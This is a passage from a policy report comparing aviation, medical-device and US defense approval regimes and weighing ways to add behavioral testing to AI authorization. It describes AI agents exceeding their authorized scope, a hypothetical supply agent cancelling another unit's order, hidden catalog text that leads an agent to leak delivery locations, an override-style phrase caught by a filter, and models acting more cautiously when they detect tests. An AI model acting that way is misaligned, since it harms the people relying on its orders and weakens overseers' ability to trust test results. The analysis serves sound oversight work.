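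Timing also limits reuse. The experts Ferreira and colleagues interviewed said DO-178C evaluators get involved early in projects that often last three to five years, and visit about three times a year. Common Criteria evaluators usually see a finished product, and their evaluation takes about a year on average. By then the vendor may have sales waiting on the certificate and be reluctant to change the design. A company that needs both approvals would save more work by bringing in the security evaluators while it can still change the design.

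Evidence can also lose its value even when the software hasn't changed. Fleischman and colleagues assumed that all approved aircraft software would need a new evaluation if someone connected it to an onboard network, because the original evaluation hadn't covered the network's dangers.

### The cost of waiting for a patch

Safety reviewers have good reason to prefer a design that doesn't change, since every change can introduce a fault and years of trouble-free use are weaker evidence that a new version is safe. But security engineers need to change software quickly once attackers learn about a flaw.

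The trade-off depends partly on how dangerous the patch itself is. As an illustration, suppose that a patch released immediately has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious fault, and that 30 days of testing would cut this to 1 in 10,000. Testing reduces the risk by:

0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009

0.0009 ÷ 30 days = 0.00003 a day, or about 1 in 33,000

If an attack would do as much harm as the fault, waiting makes sense only while the chance of a successful attack is below about 1 in 33,000 a day. Nobody can measure that chance accurately, but it probably rises sharply when someone publishes instructions for exploiting the flaw. If so, a fixed waiting period would be too long for some patches and too short for others.

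Certificates also become outdated quickly when software is released frequently. An expert in the study by Ferreira and colleagues described software that developers rebuild daily or even hourly. If a product is rebuilt daily and its evaluation takes a year, the certificate will describe a version about 365 builds old. A certificate can also remain valid after a vulnerability is found in the product. Ferreira and colleagues found it alarming that vendors didn't have to recertify products containing a vulnerable version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

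### How aviation approves software changes

FAA rules divide changes to an aircraft's approved design into minor changes, which have no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and major ones. Minor changes get a simpler approval. For software, the developer analyzes which parts a change could affect, then repeats the relevant reviews and tests. Ferreira and colleagues found that evaluators don't re-examine the unmodified parts, although a major change can require complete recertification.

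DO-178C has separate sections on modifying existing software, installing it in a different aircraft and changing the tools used to develop it, according to the contents list reproduced in FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014).

EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* also lets a company reuse its established DO-178B processes for new software under certain conditions. The processes must have no known deficiencies that leave an objective unmet, and must have already produced software for a certified product at the same level or a higher one. This is sensible for safety, but a record of producing correct software isn't evidence that the process can handle a new kind of attack.

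This approach makes quick patches easiest where designers have kept critical and noncritical software apart. An airline can update a passenger entertainment system without invalidating the evidence for the flight controls, if the separation holds. A flaw in level A software is harder to patch, because the developer has to repeat demanding checks while the flaw remains.

The update system needs protection too. Fleischman and colleagues recommended that aircraft accept only digitally signed software and check the installed copy often, perhaps several times an hour, in case someone has replaced it.

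### How the FDA treats security patches

The patches that section 524B requires generally don't need advance FDA review if they only strengthen security. However, the FDA's 2026 guidance lists changes that may affect cybersecurity and may require a new application, including new encryption or authentication methods, new connections and a different way of delivering updates. If a listed change needs an application, the manufacturer should submit the full security documentation. Replacing an outdated encryption method is usually a security improvement, but a mistake in the replacement could leave a device exposed or prevent a doctor from connecting to it.

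The guidance treats a change to an algorithm as unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's architecture, structure and connections stay the same. The manufacturer can then submit much less security information, mainly about critical vulnerabilities and its list of components. But the same change could greatly affect safety, for instance if the algorithm calculates a dose.

Safety and security conflict again when an update goes wrong. The safest response for patients may be to reinstall the previous version, but that version may contain the flaw that the update fixed, and an attacker could force a device back to it. The FDA recommends blocking such rollbacks unless they are absolutely necessary for safety, and keeping a record of each one. It suggests, as one solution, that the manufacturer sign a special authorization for the older version.

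Updates also leave different versions in use, because hospitals don't all install them at once. The FDA wants manufacturers to assess new vulnerabilities for every version still in the field. It also recommends regular security testing after release, for example once a year.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Manufacturers of AI-enabled devices often want to retrain a model when they have more data. If each new version needed a separate application, patients might have to wait months for an improvement. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review the planned changes, and the method for checking them, in advance. The FDA already supported such plans when Congress gave them a clear legal basis in 2022, in the same act that created the security requirements for devices.

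The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. It recommends three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, retraining, performance tests and delivery of the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan allows retraining so that the software can read images from new scanners, and requires each new version to detect at least 92 percent of strokes in a fixed test set. If a retrained version detects 93 percent and passes the plan's other tests, the company can release it without a new application. If the company wants the software to look for tumors as well, it needs a new FDA review because the plan doesn't cover that use.

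The law also guards against gradual drift. When another manufacturer compares its product with a device that has a plan, it must use the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, not one changed later under the plan. The FDA can require the maker of the device with the plan to notify the agency if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

In February 2020, the FDA authorized heart ultrasound software that uses AI to guide the person taking the images. The authorization included an early example of a change control plan for future modifications. The FDA has authorized other plans since, but there is little public evidence about how well they work. A manufacturer that follows its plan doesn't submit a new application for each update, and it keeps the test results in its own records. So outsiders can't easily find out how many updates companies have released this way, or how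 often a retrained model failed the agreed tests.

These plans suit changes that a manufacturer can foresee. A manufacturer cannot describe a patch for an undiscovered vulnerability, but it could agree with the FDA in advance on how to test and deliver such a patch.

### Continuous authorization

Under continuous authorization, which has no fixed expiry date, the authorizing official approves how a team builds, checks and monitors its software. The team can then release new versions without asking for a new signature each time.

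The Department of Defense set three main conditions in a February 2022 memo. The team must continuously monitor its security controls, be able to respond to attacks in real time, and use an approved method for developing software securely. In practice, automated tools scan each new version for known vulnerabilities and unsafe settings before release, and monitoring continues once the software is running. The official can withdraw the authorization if the results deteriorate.

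This removes much of the reason to delay a security patch. It also avoids relying on annual assessments, which the FAA had missed for several of the ground systems that GAO examined. But the official has to trust the tools, which can report only what someone has set them up to measure.

Like the RMF's seven steps, the tools mostly measure security, so an update that makes a pump miscalculate doses could pass their checks and be running within an hour. A change control plan would require a dosing test before release, but the plan might not reveal an attack that began the following week. An agency that frequently updates an AI model needs both kinds of check, since a retrained model can behave differently even when its security controls are unchanged.

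## What US defense authorization of AI assesses today

The Department of Defense has detailed rules for protecting AI systems from attackers, but much less detailed rules for checking how those systems behave when not under attack. Congress addressed both subjects in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. ("Authorization" here means Congress authorizing defense programs, not an official letting a system onto a network.) Sections 1512 and 1513 cover security. Section 1533 comes closest to requiring behavioral assessment, but the framework it calls for isn't due until June 2027.

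### Security: sections 1512 and 1513

Section 1512 gave the department 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to put a cybersecurity policy for AI in place. The text is in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The policy must cover attacks specific to AI, such as model theft, model tampering and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. It must also set standards for testing and monitoring AI systems to protect them "against corruption and unauthorized manipulation".

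Security testers therefore do examine some behavior. If a tester plants an instruction in a file and a coding assistant obeys it, the assistant fails a test for prompt injection, which section 1512 covers. The policy doesn't have to cover the same mistake when no attacker caused it.

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI and write them into its contracts. The standards are stricter where the risk of theft or tampering is higher. Contractors would have to protect the software they use to evaluate whether a model is trustworthy, but section 1513 doesn't require them to do that evaluation.

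Other rules also address security. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1521, which sets mandatory timelines for authorizing officials who review cloud services. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual on testing systems against cyberattack during development, took effect in February.

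### Behavior: section 1533

Section 1533, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), creates a team led by the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models, which has to include:

- performance standards and testing procedures
- requirements for documenting how developers built a model
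- compliance with the department's ethical principles for AI
- methods for assessing models and time periods for validating them
- security requirements, including those of FedRAMP, the government's program for authorizing cloud services
- procedures for using other agencies' assessments

This list is broad enough to include a test of whether a model stays within its instructions, but it doesn't mention one. The team will decide what "performance" means. If the team measures only how often a model gives the right answer, a model that completes every task but also changes files it shouldn't touch might score well.

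The act also names the offices that must have a representative on the team. They include chief information officers, AI officers and the heads of acquisition, but not the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office wrote the department's manual on testing AI in realistic conditions. The Secretary of Defense can add that office.

By January 2028 the department must use the framework to assess every "major" AI system. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports military operations or other departmental functions, and it is part of, or materially affects, an information system that has a high-impact rating or would cause serious harm "if compromised". The last condition comes from security, so whether a system is covered depends partly on the damage an attacker could do.

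The user threshold could leave out some of the most dangerous systems. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that few people might have access to some of the most powerful ones. A planning tool used by 40 officers could influence an airstrike without qualifying as a major system, while an office assistant used by 5,000 clerks might qualify. However, the act directs the team to match the level of assessment to the risk of each use and to write guidelines for future models of any kind. The framework could therefore still cover the planning tool, but the department wouldn't have to assess it by the deadline.

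### What was due and what has appeared

| Deadline | What is due | Section |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | The assessment team is in place | 1533 |
| June 16, 2026 | The AI cybersecurity policy | 1512 |
| June 16, 2026 | An update to Congress on contractor security | 1513 |
| August 31, 2026 | A report to Congress on the department's AI security practices | 1512 |
| January 1, 2027 | The department names offices to lead on AI in their own fields | 1533 |
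| June 1, 2027 | The assessment framework | 1533 |
| January 1, 2028 | Assessments of all major AI systems | 1533 |

The department doesn't appear to have published any of the four items due by the end of August, including the section 1512 report. It may still have met the deadlines, because the update and the report go to congressional committees. Section 1533 requires only a briefing to Congress once the team exists. The contractor security framework has no deadline of its own.

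Section 1535 required the AI Futures Steering Committee, a group of senior officials who would plan for more advanced AI, to exist by April 1. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues again found no public sign of whether it did. The committee's report to Congress, due on January 31, 2027, must include a policy for evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks.

### The test manual and its exclusion

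The Department of Defense's binding *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in effect since December 9, 2024, already addresses many of the right questions about AI behavior. It covers operational testing, which checks whether equipment works in realistic conditions, and live fire testing, which for AI includes attacks such as poisoned data.

Under the manual, testers must keep some test data that the developers never see, so that a model can't pass by having learned the answers. They measure how often a system correctly performs its assigned tasks and how often it performs unintended ones. They must also describe emergent behavior, meaning unexpected behavior that nobody explicitly programmed, and find out whether users can recognize it and react in time. Once the system is in use, they must support monitoring and rollback to an earlier version.

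But paragraph 1.1.b excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. It would apply to software that picks out tanks in photographs, but not to a chatbot or an AI agent that writes and runs code.

The exclusion had a reasonable basis in 2024. A tester can show an image classifier 10,000 photographs and count its mistakes, but an agent can take many routes through the same task, and two testers may disagree about whether a particular step was within its instructions. A mandatory test that measured the wrong thing could give officials false confidence.

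The department was using the technology before the procedures were in place, though. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers generative AI from companies including Google and xAI (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*).

The manual is probably still in force. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, a list of defense acquisition policies with entries as recent as April 2026, still lists the December 2024 instruction that the manual implements. The department doesn't appear to have extended the manual to generative AI.

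The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) is a guidebook on testing AI during development. It treats emergent behavior and users' trust as critical subjects for testing, because finding a problem late can mean costly rework. Developers can follow it for a generative model, but it is not mandatory.

Congress was more specific about the intelligence agencies. Section 6603 of the same act calls for testing standards for common uses of AI, and the Congressional Research Service lists safety, accountability and trustworthiness among the qualities the tests must evaluate.

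### Whether a bad result can stop an authorization

None of these rules makes a security authorization depend on a behavioral test. For a generative model, they don't require anyone to run such a test before the authorizing official decides, send the official the result, or set a score the model must reach. An official who saw an alarming result could still refuse to sign, because the risk the official accepts includes harm to the mission and to people.

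The operational test manual requires the department's chief information officer to help synchronize operational testing with the cybersecurity program. It also requires program managers to follow his office's guidance on fitting testing and the Risk Management Framework into an acquisition from the start. These requirements don't give testers a veto over the authorization. Test results support decisions about acquiring a system, so a failed test could stop a purchase or send the system back for more work. That protection is weaker when the department adds a new commercial model to a platform it already runs, because there may be no separate purchase to stop.

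Section 1533 could change this. The team must develop "governance structures" for deploying models and a process for approving each use, and it could require a satisfactory behavioral assessment for approval. But the act doesn't specify what should happen to a system that does badly on the assessment. Basumallik and colleagues criticize the act for leaving terms such as "governance structures" undefined, but accept that Congress had reason not to put technical thresholds in a law that would be hard to update.

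### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In the company's internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

If the department had wanted to use that model as an agent on one of its networks, an assessor following the Risk Management Framework would have checked whether only approved users could access the model, whether the network encrypted its data and whether logs recorded the model's actions. Even if every control had worked as designed, the assessment could still have missed the model's tendency to exceed its scope, because assessments of security controls aren't designed to find it.

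Security controls would still have limited the damage. An agent without permission to open the payroll files can't change them, even if it misreads its instructions. But an agent needs some permissions to be useful, and it can misuse the ones it has.

For illustration, suppose that 500 people each give the agent four tasks a day, that it goes beyond its instructions in 1 task out of 200, and that permissions block nine out of ten of those attempts:

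500 × 4 = 2,000 tasks a day

2,000 ÷ 200 = 10 attempts a day

10 × 0.1 = 1 unauthorized action a day

The assessor could confirm that the permissions were in place. But an official deciding whether to accept one unauthorized action a day would also need to know the 1 in 200 rate, and only a test of the model's behavior can provide an estimate beforehand. Someone might be able to work out the rate later by comparing the agent's logged actions with what its users had asked for.

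OpenAI ran such tests and acted on the results. The department could ask a vendor for its test results, but it would be relying on a company that loses sales when it withholds a model. The planned framework could require independent tests, but until it exists, the authorization process has no standard step for them.

### Pressure to deploy faster

The House wants the department to adopt new models much sooner. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposes an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" that aims to make AI systems available on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The framework is in section 1512 of the bill, which is unrelated to section 1512 of the 2026 act.

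The proposal describes security testing in some detail, including simulated attacks and supply chain checks. To save time, authorizing officials could reuse evidence from earlier authorizations and rely on continuous monitoring. Bringing in a new model would involve "technical assessments", and a registry would record each version's performance. These provisions leave room for behavioral tests, but the bill doesn't specifically require them.

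The bill would also require the new framework to work with other frameworks. It names sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 act but not section 1533, though the department could add section 1533 because the list isn't exhaustive. Deployments would also have to comply with existing test requirements, but that adds little for generative AI while the operational test manual excludes it. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer would have to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update AI systems, and report to Congress each year on progress toward the 30-day goal. The bill would not require the officer to report how often models fail their assessments.

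The section 1533 framework is due on June 1, 2027. If the bill passed and the department met the goal, a model released that day would be in use by July 1. The first assessments under the framework could come as much as six months later.

A good argument for fast approval is that delays keep people on an older model, which may be less capable and less reliable at following instructions. Slow authorizations have similarly kept outdated medical devices in hospitals. Thirty days could be enough to run a prepared set of behavioral tests, but probably not to design one.

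Section 1501 of the House bill deals with behavior after deployment. It would create a program to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and its definition of a vulnerability includes a systemic issue that could cause "unauthorized or unintended behavior". Reports from one office could warn others about a model that exceeds its scope, but only after someone has noticed a problem.

None of this is law yet. The committee approved the bill 44 to 12 on June 4, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The House passed it 219 to 206 on July 22. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* mentions that the passed bill includes the incident program but does not mention the rapid deployment framework, so it is unclear whether the framework survived. The Senate committee's version would standardize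 the Risk Management Framework across the military services, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Senator Tim Kaine predicts in Defense Daily's *Kaine* that Congress will settle the defense policy and spending bills at the same time.

The executive branch is also pressing for speed. The department's January 2026 AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what people intend, so the department is accepting in advance some of the risk that a behavioral assessment would measure. Under the strategy, it also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to address obstacles to AI adoption. Kraus thinks the section 1533 framework may emphasize safety less than the act's wording suggests. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum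 gave the department 120 days to update its purchasing so it can bring in the most advanced models quickly. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how that work would fit with the team's guidelines.

Executive Order 14409 rejects licensing for AI, which would require developers to get the government's permission before offering a model to the public, much as an aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate. Without licensing, the department can't assume that another agency has already judged a model's behavior, as a military hospital can with an FDA-cleared pump. But the department can still test a model before using it on its own networks and, like any customer, refuse a model that fails.

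## Ways to add behavioral assessment to AI authorization, tested against the precedents

If the Department of Defense tests a model's behavior before using it, someone has to receive the results and have the power to act on them. The approvals for aircraft, nuclear plants, medical devices and military equipment suggest four ways to arrange this, though the department could also add no approval.

| Option | Nearest precedent | Support for using it with AI |
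|---|---|---|
| Add behavior to the security authorization | Medical devices, where one approval took on a second subject | Inference |
| Run a separate behavioral process that feeds one decision | Aircraft certification | Close to a published proposal, mostly by defense department staff |
| Keep two sets of rules with an interface duty | US nuclear plants | Inference |
| Require two signatures | Military aircraft and hospital equipment | Inference |
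| Add no new approval | Current practice for generative AI | The department's 2026 AI strategy leans this way but doesn't argue for it directly |

"Inference" means that the argument comes from how another industry works. It doesn't mean that nobody has proposed the same arrangement for AI.

### An agent that handles supply requests

Suppose a military logistics office runs a language model as an agent on a classified network. Units send it requests in plain English. For each request, the agent checks the stock, looks up the unit's location and places an order. It handles 1,000 requests a day, and a person approves only the most expensive orders.

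Three things could go wrong:

- A unit urgently needs a generator and none is in stock, so the agent cancels another unit's order to free one. Nobody has authorized it to cancel orders, and no attacker is involved.
- A supplier's catalog contains hidden text that tells the agent to copy delivery locations into an order form. The form leaves the classified network, and the supplier can read it.
- Security staff cut off the agent's access to the schedule of unit movements, to limit what an intruder could learn through it. The agent keeps using the last address on file and sends drinking water to a base that the unit has left.

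### Adding behavior to the security authorization

The department could start on this option soonest. No system may run on its networks without an authorizing official's signature, so bad behavioral results would go to someone who can already refuse to authorize the system. Behavioral requirements would join the list of security controls, and the same assessor would test both. The FDA did the reverse when it added security to its safety review without creating a second approval.

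The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sketches a program that could serve as a template. It would authorize AI developers whose systems federal agencies use. A program office would set an impact level based on how agencies use the model and how sensitive the data is. An accredited outside firm would test the developer's security, and the office would then decide whether to grant an authorization to operate. The authorization might last two years, with a reassessment after any major model update.

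The RAND program would protect models against tampering, theft and hostile manipulation. It wouldn't test whether an intact model stays within its instructions, so using it to assess behavior would go beyond what the study proposes.

For the supply agent, a security assessor would check permissions, plant hostile text in catalogs and run a set of ordinary requests. The authorizing official would sign alone. A new model version would trigger the same tests or, if the system had a continuous authorization, automated tests without a new signature.

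The canceled generator is the failure a security assessor is most likely to miss. The assessor knows how to look for open ports and stolen passwords, but may not think to include a shortage in the test requests or know that canceling another unit's order is not allowed. Adding checklist items doesn't supply that knowledge. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organizations under rigid standards may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise.

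### A behavioral process that feeds one decision

In aviation, security specialists follow their own process, and one authority then judges the whole aircraft. If AI authorization worked the same way, people who understand supply work could design the behavioral tests, and one official would still see all the evidence.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes something close to this. Five of its seven authors worked in the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who leads the assessment team that section 1533 created. It is a research paper, not department policy, but it shows how some of that office's staff have approached the problem.

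The framework starts from one claim, that within its defined scope the system will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks". The program divides this into smaller claims and gathers evidence for each one, reusing what it can from existing safety, cybersecurity, performance and legal reviews. The work has three phases:

1. The program describes the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse. It also decides what evidence each claim needs and how reviewers will accept it.
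2. Assessors test the system, developers fix what the tests reveal, and assessors check the fixes. This continues until reviewers accept the whole case.
3. Once the system is in use, the program monitors it and controls changes. It reassesses the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when an unanticipated risk appears.

Kapusta and colleagues argue that the department's present reviews are conducted separately and miss hazards that span more than one review. In their example, a penetration testing team looks for familiar software weaknesses, while a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither considers whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously. They also say that separate reviews waste time because developers must rerun tests or write slightly different reports for each office.

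The example is hypothetical, and the paper has no data on how often such gaps occur. It also doesn't specify who should accept the case or how much risk is too much, so a program could follow the framework with one official or several.

If there were a single authorization decision, supply specialists and test engineers would examine the agent's behavior, and security assessors would examine its defenses. The authorizing official, or someone more senior who is responsible for both the network and the supply mission, would sign once. After a model update, the program would identify the claims the update could affect and repeat the tests that support them. For a wholly new model, it would probably have to repeat nearly all the behavioral tests.

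A bad result could still lose its force on the way to the official. Suppose that testers give the agent 500 requests during simulated shortages, and it cancels another unit's order in 3 of them. A summary might report this as 99.4 percent correct. If 50 real requests a day involve a shortage, the result looks different:

50 × 3/500 = 0.3 wrongful cancellations a day, or about 2 a week

The official needs the second figure and some idea of what the canceled orders might contain. Abbott had a similar problem when it failed to accurately incorporate an outside security assessment into its own risk ratings.

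### Two sets of rules and a duty to check changes

The best reason to copy the nuclear arrangement is that AI systems change often, and some of the worst conflicts may appear only after approval. The department would have separate rules for behavior and security, and the program office would have to check whether a change under one set of rules caused harm under the other.

As with nuclear plants, separate rules would also let the department update its defenses quickly and keep the details secret, while sharing ordinary supply tests with vendors.

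The interface duty would be most useful in the case of the misdirected water. Security staff would have to ask the logistics office what the agent uses the movement schedule for before cutting off its access. The two offices might then replace the schedule with a small program that gives the agent only the delivery point for the order it is handling. An intruder could learn much less from the agent, and the water would still reach the unit.

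Each office would test the agent under its own rules. The authorizing official would sign for security and the program manager would sign a record of the interface check, but nobody would sign for the combined risk. A model update would count as a change under both sets of rules. New instructions, tools and data access should also count, because any of these can change what an agent does even if the model stays the same.

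The hidden text in the catalog could go undetected if each office assumed that the other had tested for it. The security office might scan the file for malicious software and find none, while the behavior office tested the system only with honest requests. The aviation industry had similar trouble telling which cybersecurity requirements came from the FAA and which from TSA.

### Two officials who can each refuse

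A second signature makes an official who doesn't depend on the network's managers responsible for assessing an agent's behavior. This matters because the department evaluates authorizing officials on how well they reduce cybersecurity risk. The second official could refuse an agent that exceeded its authority even if its cybersecurity was excellent.

The department could also match the official's rank to the possible harm, as it does for equipment safety. A program manager might accept the behavioral risk of an agent that orders office chairs, while a more senior official would decide whether to accept the risk of one that orders ammunition.

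The supply agent would go through a behavioral test office and a security assessor, each reporting to a different official, and both officials would have to approve each major model update. Suppose that the vendor releases a new version every three months, the behavioral review takes two months and the security review takes one:

2 + 1 = 3 months if one review follows the other

Each version would then receive approval on the day its successor came out. Running the reviews at the same time would cut the wait to two months and give the logistics office one month to use each version before the next came out.

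Meanwhile, the office would keep using the old version, even if the new one had fixed the cancellation problem. People may also bypass a slow process. Mitch and colleagues report that delays in FedRAMP led some agencies to use services the program hadn't certified. Using an uncertified service would be harder on a classified network, but a supply officer could still type requests into another approved tool that nobody had tested for that purpose.

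### Adding no new approval

The case for this option is that behavioral tests aren't yet good enough to control access to useful technology. If an official approves an agent based on an unreliable test, people may trust the agent more than they should. The department excluded generative AI from its operational test manual until test procedures mature, and requiring an approval now could entrench poor procedures.

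Bloomfield and Rushby, specialists in critical systems who describe themselves as outsiders to AI research, support part of this argument in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). They say that random testing, attempts to provoke bad behavior and other black-box tests "deliver very low confidence". But they conclude that AI needs stronger methods and additional safeguards.

The other part of the case is speed, since each month of review leaves units without the agent or with a worse one. Executive Order 14409 reflects a related worry about government gatekeeping, though it concerns the public release of models rather than the department's own purchases.

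Without a new approval, the vendor would test the model and the logistics office might try it on old requests. The authorizing official would approve only the model's security. An updated model could go into use as soon as it passed the security checks. The office could easily miss the canceled generator and might find out only when the other unit complained.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agent orders. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether people could recover from it. At two wrongful cancellations a week, an office that took three weeks to notice would have six orders to restore. Six cancelled orders for chairs would be a nuisance, but six for blood could kill people. Adding no approval is therefore a reasonable choice for small, reversible tasks but a poor one for urgent medical supplies.

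### How far the analogy with aircraft and devices holds

An infusion pump has a specified function, engineers know many of the ways it can fail, and its design may stay the same for years. A general-purpose model can do tasks as different as writing poetry and ordering fuel. A list of its possible failures would never be complete, and the vendor may replace it within months.

Bloomfield and Rushby show where this causes trouble by dividing traditional safety engineering into eight steps:

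1. Describe the environment in which the system will work.
2. State what the system must do.
3. Identify how it could cause harm.
4. Write safety requirements.
5. Check that those requirements deal with the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the finished system meets the requirements.
8. Assemble the argument that it is safe enough.

The first five steps are hard for the developer of a general-purpose model, who doesn't know where people will use it. The sixth and seventh are hard for any machine-learning system, because nobody understands in detail how it produces a particular result.

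The department can recover much of the first five steps by approving the supply agent instead of the underlying model. The department knows the network, the units and the ordering rules, so it can identify a wrongful cancellation as a hazard and forbid it. Similarly, the FAA certifies airplanes, engines and propellers but approves software only as part of one of them. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for behavioral tests of AI agents, also argues that evaluators should examine the agent in its environment rather than the model alone.

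But users can widen that environment. A clerk who finds the agent helpful may ask it to plan a convoy, which nobody considered when writing the requirements. The department could remove the tools and data the agent needs for such jobs, but it can't easily stop someone from asking for advice.

This work also deserves more attention than it usually gets. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure at step 7. They trace the failures to step 5 and the steps before it, with the 737 MAX crashes as an extreme example. A department that put all its effort into testing the agent, without first working out what the agent must never do, would neglect the part that has failed in aviation.

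### How many tests would be enough?

Verification is where the analogy is weakest. Suppose that the department wants 95 percent confidence that the agent exceeds its instructions in fewer than 1 request in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 30,000 independent tests would be:

0.9999³⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ = about 0.05

The agent would therefore have to pass about 30,000 tests without a failure. If a specialist needed 2 minutes to judge each order, checking them all would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's work. A computer could spot an unauthorized cancellation instantly, but a person might have to decide whether ordering 400 blankets was a sensible response to a vague request.

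Testers would need about 3 billion clean results to show a rate of 1 in a billion by the same method. Aviation relies on development assurance for software instead of testing it this way, but developers can't trace a trained model's requirements to its code, because no particular line corresponds to "do not cancel another unit's order".

The results of the 30,000 tests also apply only to the version tested, and only if the test requests resemble real ones. A relief valve behaves differently in a plant than on a test bench only if the physical conditions differ. A language model's output depends on everything in its input, which may include signs of a test, such as invented unit names or unusually tidy requests. If a model acts more cautiously when those signs are present, a perfect score could be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

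Testers can reduce this problem by using copies of real requests that the vendor hasn't seen and by checking the agent's logs after deployment. But they can't rule the problem out, which is a good reason not to make approval depend on tests alone.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend guards, separate programs that check what a system is about to do. A guard can be much simpler than the system it checks. In this case, the ordering software could block any cancellation until the unit that placed the order confirms it. Engineers could verify that rule by ordinary means, and it would hold whichever model the agent used.

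A second language model would be a weaker guard. Suppose that the agent makes a serious mistake in 1 request out of 1,000 and a second model misses 1 in 100 of those mistakes. If the two fail independently:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

But if the models learned from similar data and the second misses half of the first one's mistakes:

1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1 in 2,000

That is 50 times worse. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers can't simply assume different components fail independently, and that it is very hard to measure how much the variety helps.

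Even a perfect guard enforces only the rules someone has written. It could stop the agent from canceling an order, but it would allow a permitted order for the wrong medicine.

### When a hostile input causes the unsafe act

An attacker who wants a pump to give an overdose usually has to alter its software or send it a forged command. But a sentence may be enough to misdirect a language model, because the model receives its instructions and the material it works on in the same form. The hidden text in the supplier's catalog could pass every check on passwords, encryption and malicious software, and the agent would still reveal the delivery locations.

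This blurs the usual division between safety and security, because the agent may act the same way whether an attacker planted the sentence or it was a stray line in an old document.

Fixing one problem can make the other worse. Suppose security staff add a filter that blocks phrases common in attacks, such as "ignore the previous request". A unit then writes, "Ignore the previous request. We need 40 batteries, not 4." The filter blocks the correction and the unit gets 4 batteries. The system passes the security test because the filter blocks the phrase, and it passes the behavioral test if testers ran that test before staff added the filter.

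The two teams should therefore share a set of tests even if their responsibilities stay separate. Security specialists can write the hostile catalogs, while supply specialists write the confusing but honest requests and judge whether the resulting orders are harmful. Both teams run all the tests on the same version with its filters on. This is easiest when a separate behavioral process informs a single decision. With two sets of rules or two signatures, somebody must first decide who is responsible for each test.

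Reporting could use existing channels, as in the nuclear industry, so that a logistics office could report the misdirected water before anyone knew the cause.

### Safety cases for AI and their critics

A safety case could combine these tests without requiring everyone to use the same method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes such cases for the most advanced general-purpose systems. The developer would write the case, an independent reviewer would examine it, and someone such as a regulator or company board would use it to make a decision.

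A safety case consists of an objective, an argument that the system meets it, supporting evidence, and the scope within which the argument applies. Unlike a checklist, it requires the developer to explain why the evidence is sufficient. For example, a checklist might record that the agent passed 5,000 tests, but in a safety case the developer would also have to explain why those tests represent the requests the agent will receive.

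Buhl and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary model whose chance of causing at least 1,000 deaths must be below 1 in 10 million a year. The developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause that many deaths. The case includes a margin for later improvements, and the developer has to write a new case once the model exceeds that margin.

An argument from inability wouldn't work for the supply agent, which is useful only because it can place orders. The department would have to argue that its safeguards were adequate, citing the guard on cancellations, the limits on spending and the tests with hostile catalogs. It could still borrow the idea of a margin by stating in advance which changes the case already covers and which would need a new case.

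The main advantage of safety cases over fixed rules is flexibility. Buhl and colleagues argue that rules for frontier AI could quickly become outdated and that developers know more about their systems than regulators do. However, decisions are less consistent, because each case needs its own review and the outcome depends heavily on the reviewer's judgment. Some inadequate cases may pass, and a regulator who relies on developers for expertise may become too sympathetic to them.

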